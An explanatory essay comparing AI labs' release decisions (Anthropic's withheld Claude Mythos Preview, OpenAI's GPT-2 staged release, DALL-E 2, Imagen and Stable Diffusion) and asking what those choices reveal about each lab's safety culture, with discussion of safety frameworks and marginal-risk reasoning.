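# When rival AI labs make different release decisions about the same dangerous capability, and what that shows about their safety cultures

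## What a release decision is, and what it can reveal about a lab

A release decision is an AI developer's choice of who may use a new model, in what form and under what limits. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general availability (release to any paying or registered user), citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a closed group of defenders instead. A week later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave vetted users tiered access to a variant of its GPT-5.4 model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

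Developers have split in much the same way several times since 2019, over text generators, image generators, voice cloning and help with biological weapons. The lab that held back may care more about safety, but it may also have waited because it had too few chips to serve the model, had no sales to lose, or was under government pressure.

### Release options

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, distinguished six levels of access to a model in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The levels differ in how much a developer can later undo.

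| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though staff may use the model | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | Weaker versions, or access for a few people, with more to follow | Any step not yet taken; the rest depends on the form of each step |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Access, at any time |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface on which outsiders build products | Access, at some cost to customers who built on it |
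| Downloadable | The model's weights (its trained parameters), to run on their own machines | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Nothing that people have already copied |

The most important distinction is between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights. A developer that hosts a model can quickly tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train the model to stop refusing requests. OpenAI's rules count publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can call for a new assessment. Even hosted access is only partly reversible, because a user who has already obtained a working attack keeps it.

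Solaiman's levels describe the channel through which a model is released. Developers now also use tiered access, which varies what the model provides through that channel depending on the user. AWS, for example, offered Claude Mythos Preview on an ordinary commercial cloud platform, but only to members of Anthropic's project (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Anthropic had outlined the idea in October 2024, in plans that remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It would judge partners by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, and this vetting would make up for looser filters.

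When a lab withholds a model from the public, its own staff usually still use it. Withholding it keeps it from malicious customers, but the model could still be stolen or do damage inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Labs also decide separately what to disclose about a model. Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

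### Dual use

Most of the abilities in dispute are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can be used for good or harm. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps both the person who wants to repair it and the person who wants to break in. Likewise, advice on growing a virus in the laboratory is useful to a vaccine researcher as well as to someone who wants to do harm.

Dual use makes it hard to infer a lab's priorities from its release decisions. Withholding a model that could help both attackers and defenders keeps it from defenders, who may need it before attackers build or steal something similar. Two labs that both put safety first could therefore reasonably make different choices about a cyber model. One might open it to thousands of security workers while the other keeps it to a few dozen organisations, because they disagree about how well vetting works and how soon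 attackers will catch up.

### Safety frameworks

The larger labs have set out in advance how they plan to make release decisions, in published policies called safety frameworks. These link levels of dangerous capability to precautions. The lab names a capability it fears, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and adds protections before going further with any model that reaches it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its list of shared features includes conditions for halting development and tests designed to bring out a model's full ability.

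The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing dangers, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

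In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools, it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and one way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to make a highly dangerous new one. A Critical model can still be released to the public. OpenAI first gave a model that designation on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later announced the model's broad release, with stronger protections, in *Safety overview* (2026). By then the company had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise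 the framework.

Anthropic's equivalent has changed more. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

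Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research.

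None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, so Anthropic was not applying one of them when it restricted Mythos Preview over its cyber abilities. OpenAI, by contrast, had two written cyber thresholds. But five days before the restriction, Anthropic had reworded its policy to make clear that it could pause a model in circumstances the policy did not cover.

These documents are largely voluntary, and the companies that wrote them also interpret and amend them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on most risk assessments. Laws have begun to require some of these practices. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit legal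 requirements in California and the European Union.

### Marginal risk

Both companies can take their competitors' actions into account when deciding whether to release a model. They rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds given what is already available elsewhere. If one lab already sells a model that will write a computer virus on request, a second such model adds less danger than the first did.

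OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards after confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic must publish a comparison of its models and protections with those of competitors when it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve.

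Anthropic also promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This promise is narrow because "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could hack better than any person or other model would not qualify on that basis alone.

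The weakness of marginal-risk reasoning is that several labs can each truthfully say they add little risk while together they add a great deal. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer sets a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own share of the total is small. Marginal-risk reasoning also makes release decisions harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether a lab followed a rival into the market because the marginal risk had fallen or because it was losing customers.

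### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Five years later, the group's *Safety Culture*, usually known as INSAG-4, defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that gives safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Because attitudes are intangible, the group looked for visible signs by which to test them.

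An AI company's safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how it acts when safety conflicts with speed, money or prestige. The conflict is essential because a lab's priorities aren't tested when, for example, it delays a model that nobody wanted to buy.

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, explained why an organisation's own account of itself is a poor guide to its culture. He distinguished three things: what a visitor can observe, such as documents and procedures; the values members profess; and the assumptions they act on without discussion. A safety framework is a document full of professed values. The underlying assumption might concern whether a launch date will move if an engineer finds a serious problem two days before it.

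Outsiders can rarely observe a lab's safety culture the way nuclear inspectors observe a plant's, by visiting and interviewing operators. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy, but the review covers procedure, not results. The company also has a channel for staff to report breaches, with quarterly updates to the board, but an outsider can learn that the channel exists without learning what staff report. Labs occasionally disclose their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic said that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The admission is a sign of candour, though the company chose what to admit and judged the lapses harmless. The main public evidence of a lab's safety culture is therefore what the lab does, and release decisions are among its most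 visible actions.

### From a decision to its cause

A decision is evidence of a strong safety culture only if a lab without one would have been less likely to make it. Probability theory gives the exact form:

odds of a strong culture after the decision = odds before × (probability of the decision given a strong culture ÷ probability of the decision given a weak one)

Invented numbers show how much depends on the last term. Suppose a lab with a strong culture would withhold a model nine times in ten, and a lab with a weak one would do so one time in ten. The ratio is 9, so an observer who began at even odds and saw the model withheld should think a strong culture nine times as likely as a weak one. Now suppose the lab also lacked the computing capacity to serve the model, so that even with a weak culture it would have withheld it eight times in ten. The ratio falls to 9/8, and the observer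 learns almost nothing from the decision. The same arithmetic applies to a release, which counts against a lab only if a more careful lab would probably have withheld the model.

A release decision is weaker evidence of a lab's safety culture if the lab was compelled to make it, just as it is if the lab was short of chips. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Only willingness is evidence of culture. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models. The pause was voluntary, but Amodei announced it in an essay that also proposed legislation, so the pause could serve a political purpose as well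 as a protective one.

Publicity also distorts the sample. Outsiders hear about restraint mostly when a lab announces it, so a lab that quietly shelves a dangerous model gets no credit for doing so.

Six questions help to separate the possible causes in a given case:

1. How similar were the capabilities? If only one lab had the dangerous ability, there is no split to explain. The labs' own test results may not settle this, because they measure against different baselines. OpenAI compares biological help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

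2. What did each lab say at the time? Its reasons are those of an interested party, but a specific reason commits the lab to something that others can check later.

3. What safeguards did it have? A lab without reliable filters or a way of verifying users may have no safe option except to wait. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for Mythos Preview in April, and it released a public model of the same class, with new protections, in June.

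4. What did it stand to gain or lose? This covers revenue, computing capacity, reputation and relations with governments. Restraint that costs a lab a great deal is stronger evidence than restraint that costs it nothing.

5. What did its own rules require? A lab may do what its framework demands, go beyond it, break it, or rewrite it shortly before the decision.

6. What happened after the rival moved? If a lab held back because its safeguards were not ready, a competitor's launch does nothing to make them ready, and a sudden release points to commercial pressure. If it held back because the ability was new to the world, the launch really does weaken its reason. A lab in that position can show its good faith by publishing the marginal-risk argument before it releases the model.

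## GPT-2, 2019: a staged release while others published

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but declined to publish the full version. AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models freely, so the refusal was itself news.

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, which lets it write one word at a time. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Given two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a plausible news report featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects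 and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried mainly that propagandists and spammers, who had needed a person to write each message, could now produce thousands, each tailored to its reader. The possible misuses it listed included misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Memories of the 2016 American election were still fresh. Shevlane, whose doctoral thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, reports that people had urged one senior employee not to release the model before the midterm elections of November 2018.

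The same employee gave Shevlane two more reasons. OpenAI wanted to break with the habit of publishing everything, partly as a symbolic act. It had also noticed Google researchers describing long, realistic article generation as an exciting use of their own model, and it wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. So even by an insider's account, OpenAI was motivated by more than fear of harm.

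### Four releases in nine months

In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it described the plan as a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside | Readers' credibility score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
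| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text | Not in the survey |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and a final report | 6.91 |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

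OpenAI gave four university groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how useful the model could be to extremists. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect text it had generated.

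In May, OpenAI listed what it weighed before each step, including how easily people could use each version, how soon others would replicate it and whether anyone was misusing it. The list included no numbers, so no one could say in advance which result would halt the schedule, and that made it harder for the experiment to fail. In April, a member of the policy team had alarmed a colleague by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions, the colleague told Shevlane.

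### What the staging measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested GPT-2 articles that a person had selected. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes their follow-up study, which removed the human selection to imitate an automated disinformation campaign. OpenAI used each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled the totals to run from 1 to 10.

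Credibility rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and by 0.19 between the 774-million version and the largest. The second increase was not statistically significant, although the largest version produced more stories with perfect marks (19 out of 200, compared with 14). Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to publish. This reasoning holds for that one step, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But a lab that compares each version only with the one before could approve any number of small steps, even if they added up to a large increase. The survey also tested only one news story, so it is weak evidence about spam or product reviews.

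OpenAI also measured how well GPT-2's output could be detected. A simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs correctly sorted human from machine text 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. In November the company published a better detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's output.

An accuracy of 95% is too low for a filter used alone. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system might need accuracy of 99.9% or more, and it recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about accounts,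 such as how fast they post.

To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written code to use it that way. Most of them understood little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own warning had prompted much of the discussion, which had died down by mid-May.

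The Middlebury team still showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training the finished model further on a narrower set of texts) on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. It then produced propaganda that mostly kept to each ideology. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that their monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminal groups, and noted that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is therefore more reliable for amateurs than for the actors with the most resources.

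### What other developers did

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some followed its example. Hugging Face held back its largest version until OpenAI released its own. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue, though it considered the fear of fake news overblown.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, made only part of Grover public, a model they had built to write fake news. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, reported that readers gave human-written propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote it. In May the team published the smaller generators, the training code and a set of detectors. It sent the largest generator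 to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted them by searching for their names online.

Zellers and colleagues argued that releasing generators was critical to defence. Grover's largest detector spotted the largest generator's articles 92% of the time. A smaller Grover detector scored 79.5% on the same articles, while a comparable version of BERT, a Google language model that does not write text from left to right, scored 68%. If a model is the best detector of its own kind of writing, keeping it private denies defenders their best tool. But OpenAI later found that a detector built on RoBERTa, another model not designed to generate text, consistently beat one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. Training on samples from the largest generator helped most, and a lab can publish samples without publishing the model.

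Zellers waited mainly because he feared that immediate publication would annoy colleagues who considered such models dangerous. He himself thought the detectors were an adequate defence. His team released the largest Grover model in September, on the grounds that other large models were public by then.

Norms mattered even more plainly in the case of Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. In June he announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information. OpenAI staff, including its policy head Jack Clark, spent an hour explaining their concerns, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would probably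 do little harm, but that it was important for researchers to get used to letting one another delay releases over safety worries before someone built a truly dangerous system.

Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. *the hacker learns to trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation at length. In it, he warned of "a race to the bottom" if researchers mocked those who delayed release. His copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. In *Addendum*, a note on his model, Leahy admitted that he had made basic errors in testing it, such as letting training data into the test. Withholding the model kept nothing dangerous off the internet and was valuable only as an example.

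Nvidia, which makes the chips many developers use to train AI, announced Megatron-LM in August. With 8.3 billion parameters, it was more than five times the size of GPT-2. Nvidia withheld the weights but published the training code, which anyone with enough chips could use to train a similar model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity after the warnings about GPT-2, though this is a rival's account. Releasing only the code also suited Nvidia's business, because code for training huge models gives people much more reason to buy its chips than a finished model does.

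Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the first public equivalent of the full GPT-2 on 22 August. Their copy scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model on standard tests of word prediction, and better than the 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay would work only if replication were difficult. They had no previous experience with language models and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They reasoned that since many others could do the same, publishing would help defenders more than attackers.

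Salesforce, a business software company, followed in September with CTRL. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest language model anyone had released publicly, and users could control its style and subject more easily than GPT-2's. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues gave openness and replicability as their reasons for publishing, and cited historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums do not work. They wrote that instead of governing themselves, they had sought review from experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups.

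That review was less thorough than it sounds. Shevlane found that Salesforce had consulted only the Partnership's staff, not its member organisations. The staff supplied a list of questions about possible harms and did not recommend a release. Salesforce answered the questions privately and declined to show Shevlane its answers. Still, the company considered misuse and published a code of conduct, though the code had no legal force. In earlier years it might not have felt the need to explain itself.

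Google gave Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team free or subsidised computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted research papers to show off its specialised chips, at a time when training such models on Nvidia's chips was harder. According to Gokaslan, Google's team also asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. OpenAI was relying on the cost of training to slow replication, but Google, a much richer company, was covering some or all of that cost for others.

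OpenAI's caution also led to some of the copying. Zellers and his colleagues had applied for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered them only a restricted demonstration of one of the smaller unreleased versions, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself. They emailed GPT-2's developers for technical advice and got no reply. Neither the students nor Salesforce told OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

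### The argument over publication

Researchers in language processing reacted badly to the February announcement. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Some resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. The charge of publicity-seeking was easy to believe because OpenAI was moving away from its nonprofit structure and raising capital that year.

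People disagreed about whether GPT-2 was special because they judged it by different measures. On a standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 17.5, against a previous record of 18.3. One researcher mocked the idea that such a small improvement had made the model dangerous. But few people had seen a machine write a page of coherent prose, and small gains in prediction can add up to a visible change in what a person can do with the output. OpenAI was right that the result was new, even though the method was mostly a matter of scale, as the critics said.

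Critics also argued that secrecy harmed science. Without the full model or its training data, other researchers could not check OpenAI's results or look for risks its staff had missed. OpenAI picked its four partners itself, and partners who depend on a lab for access have a reason not to embarrass it. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford researchers suggested having a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it over unflattering findings.

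OpenAI had anticipated some of this. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and said that the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work. In its 2018 charter, it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It also conceded from the start that others could reproduce the model, and claimed only that its decision would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. The senior employee told Shevlane more bluntly that if researchers did not change their habits while the stakes seemed laughable, they would not be ready when the stakes were real.

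This reply is hard to refute by showing that GPT-2 was harmless, because a staged release can be useful practice even if the model is not dangerous. But OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model, and a public that hears such a warning and then sees no harm may discount the next one. The rehearsal would also have been more convincing if OpenAI had stated a test for ending it.

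The norm did gain some acceptance. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the August report, acknowledged that the decision had annoyed many researchers but concluded that some sort of gatekeeping made sense. Early in 2020, Google withheld the weights of a chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not publish a 17-billion-parameter model. Shevlane argues that companies could follow OpenAI's example more easily than universities because they had managers who could block a release, and press officers and lawyers who worried about one.

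### Finishing after the others had published

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, more than ten weeks after OpenGPT-2 appeared. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

The dates support that explanation. On 20 August, two days before the Brown students published, OpenAI had said that it expected to release the largest version in a few months, and it kept to that plan. It also used the time, since Kreps and McCain finished their second study in October. But the senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision, and OpenAI had cited replication by others as early as May. Competitors' releases therefore influenced the schedule throughout, even if they did not visibly speed it up.

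The restraint had stopped offering protection in August, when anyone could download a near-equivalent model. Shevlane estimates that staging delayed a malicious actor's access to such a model by about four to seven months, and he calls the effort a partial success. Solaiman and colleagues had struggled to find out how far other groups had got with replication, so they urged labs to build channels for discussing unpublished work.

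The episode is modest evidence of a safety culture. OpenAI's policy team had enough influence to hold back a prominent result, and the company went against its profession's expectations and published findings that weakened its original warning. But it gave up little by delaying. OpenAI was giving GPT-2 away, so it had no sales to lose, and the controversy brought attention to a company seeking investment. A lab with little concern for safety might have found the same choice attractive. OpenAI did face ridicule from other researchers, which it had expected, according to the employee who spoke to Shevlane.

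No partner reported a danger grave enough to stop the staged release, so no one learned whether OpenAI would have stopped it. The absence of visible misuse doesn't show that staging worked either, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*, a comment on Clark's retrospective essay about the decision, that a model of GPT-2's class by then cost about $20 to train. Clark concluded that one can be right about where a technology is heading and still badly misjudge when the harm will arrive. He had moved to Anthropic by then, as had Dario Amodei, another of the seven people who wrote the February post, so the decision may reveal as much about the people who made it as about OpenAI.

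## Image generators and chatbots, 2022 to 2023: restraint dropped after a rival's launch

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator, and again held back from a general release. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022), published that day, described a user typing "a corgi on a beach" and receiving a realistic picture of one. At first OpenAI admitted about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May Google described its own system, Imagen, but did not release it. Stability AI, a start-up, published the weights of a third system, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August. OpenAI removed the DALL-E 2 waitlist 37 days later.

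These image generators are diffusion models. The developer adds random noise to millions of captioned pictures and trains a model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words. In Imagen, a language model first converts the words into numbers. One diffusion model then generates a picture 64 pixels square, and two more enlarge it to 1,024 pixels square. The same technique can produce a magazine cover, a fake photograph of a politician or a sexual image of a classmate.

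### DALL-E 2 behind a waitlist

OpenAI feared that people would commit fraud with fake images of celebrities and politicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. The company asked its first users not to share realistic images that included faces. Jang (2022) reported in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that those users had made more than 3 million images after six weeks. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible rule violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, which is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images.

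The rate was low, but OpenAI had measured it among users it had picked, who knew the company was watching. The rate also excluded violations that nobody flagged. OpenAI responded cautiously. It began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist and said it hoped to go faster as it gained confidence.

| Date (2022) | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Main limits or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | About 200 trusted users | No sharing of realistic faces |
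| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | The same |
| June | The same growing group | Faces of invented people allowed, public figures blocked |
| 20 July | A million people, invited over several weeks | Paid credits; no uploads of realistic faces |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Sexual and violent images still blocked |
| 3 November | Developers too, through an API | Outside companies could build it into their products |

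OpenAI's biggest change of pace came in July, when it promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite a million people within weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 a week, that would have taken about 19 years. The company cited better filters, a technique to stop the model reproducing real people's faces, and monitoring by software and staff. It had also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. On the day of the announcement, it began charging $15 for about 460 images beyond a free monthly allowance and allowed users to sell what they made. This gave OpenAI a direct commercial interest in wider access a month before Stable Diffusion's public release.

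### Imagen, described but not released

Google's Imagen was at least as capable as DALL-E 2 in Google's own tests. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Imagen paper, compared the two on a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, where lower is better. The researchers also wrote 200 difficult prompts and showed people sets of eight pictures from each system. The raters preferred Imagen's pictures, both for their quality and for how well they matched the prompts.

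Google gave several reasons for releasing neither Imagen's code nor a public demonstration. People could misuse the model, including for harassment and misinformation. Google had also trained it partly on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's early checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes. It also drew people less convincingly than other subjects. The paper warned other developers against building products on such models without close attention to their training data.

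A rival's launch could not fix the specific problems that had led Google to withhold Imagen, such as pornography in its training data and stereotypes about who becomes a doctor. OpenAI faced a similar problem and chose to filter its data, adjust the output and admit users gradually. Google could have tried the same. In the Imagen paper, Google acknowledged the value of outside auditing and promised future work on how to allow it without unrestricted access.

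A less flattering reading is that Google was protecting its reputation and its search business. An offensive picture from Imagen would have embarrassed Google, while the same picture from a start-up might have drawn little notice. Google's reported request that the Brown students release their copy of GPT-2 supports this reading, since it suggests that Google worried more about headlines than about the model.

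Yet a company concerned only with its image would hardly have published a list of its own model's biases. It could have kept quiet about Imagen, or shown the best pictures and said the model was unfinished. Google had also declined to publish a chatbot's weights in 2020, citing safety and bias, so the Imagen decision was consistent with its earlier practice. Google may have been concerned about both safety and its image, and either concern was a reason to withhold the model. The paper described Imagen as research and put consumer products largely outside its scope, so withholding the model cost Google no existing sales. For that reason the decision is weak evidence of a safety culture, as was OpenAI's delay of GPT-2.

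### Stable Diffusion as open weights

Midjourney, a hosted image generator, was the first of OpenAI's competitors to open to the public. It began an open beta about a week after OpenAI's July announcement and gave each tester 25 free prompts, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney*. The same article still ranked DALL-E 2 first by a wide margin. People on OpenAI's waitlist could now use Midjourney instead, but its developer could still change the rules or close an account.

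Stability AI gave up that control after a brief staged release of its own. In the second week of August it gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, and within about two weeks it released the model publicly. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. Stability AI's *Celebrating one year of Stable Diffusion* names researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway ML as partners in the public release.

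Stable Diffusion's safeguards relied on the goodwill of whoever downloaded the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The release also included a classifier, a second program that checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones. The classifier was on by default, but users could "readily" adjust its settings. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it on their own machines, where Stability AI could not see what they made.

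Stability AI said that it had worked hard on a safe and ethical release, with help from lawyers and ethics staff at Hugging Face. It believed in openness as a principle, but as a small company it also stood to gain attention, users and outside improvements by giving its model away. It later announced $101 million in funding for open-source AI. Its motives are therefore as hard to judge as Google's, because it would have published the weights whether it sincerely thought open access would do more good than harm or mainly wanted to catch up with OpenAI. The thin safeguards are better evidence of its safety culture, since in either case it could have removed explicit material from the training data, as OpenAI had, before publishing weights that it could never recall.

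### Why OpenAI dropped the waitlist

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone on 28 September, 175 days after announcing it. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gave improved safety as the reason and mentioned no competitor. The company said that experience with real users had made wider access possible, that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and that it had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

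At least one customer noticed the competition anyway. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022), a blog post from the same day, quotes a user who thought it amazing that DALL-E had "missed the boat" after launching with no equal.

Three things had changed since April, and each could have led to the decision.

The safeguards had improved, at least on paper. OpenAI began blocking images of public figures in June and described further protections in some detail in July. Its September account was vaguer, and gave no equivalent of the violation rate it had published in May, even though the company was about to open access to everyone. Outsiders could not tell whether the filters had crossed some threshold or had just continued to improve.

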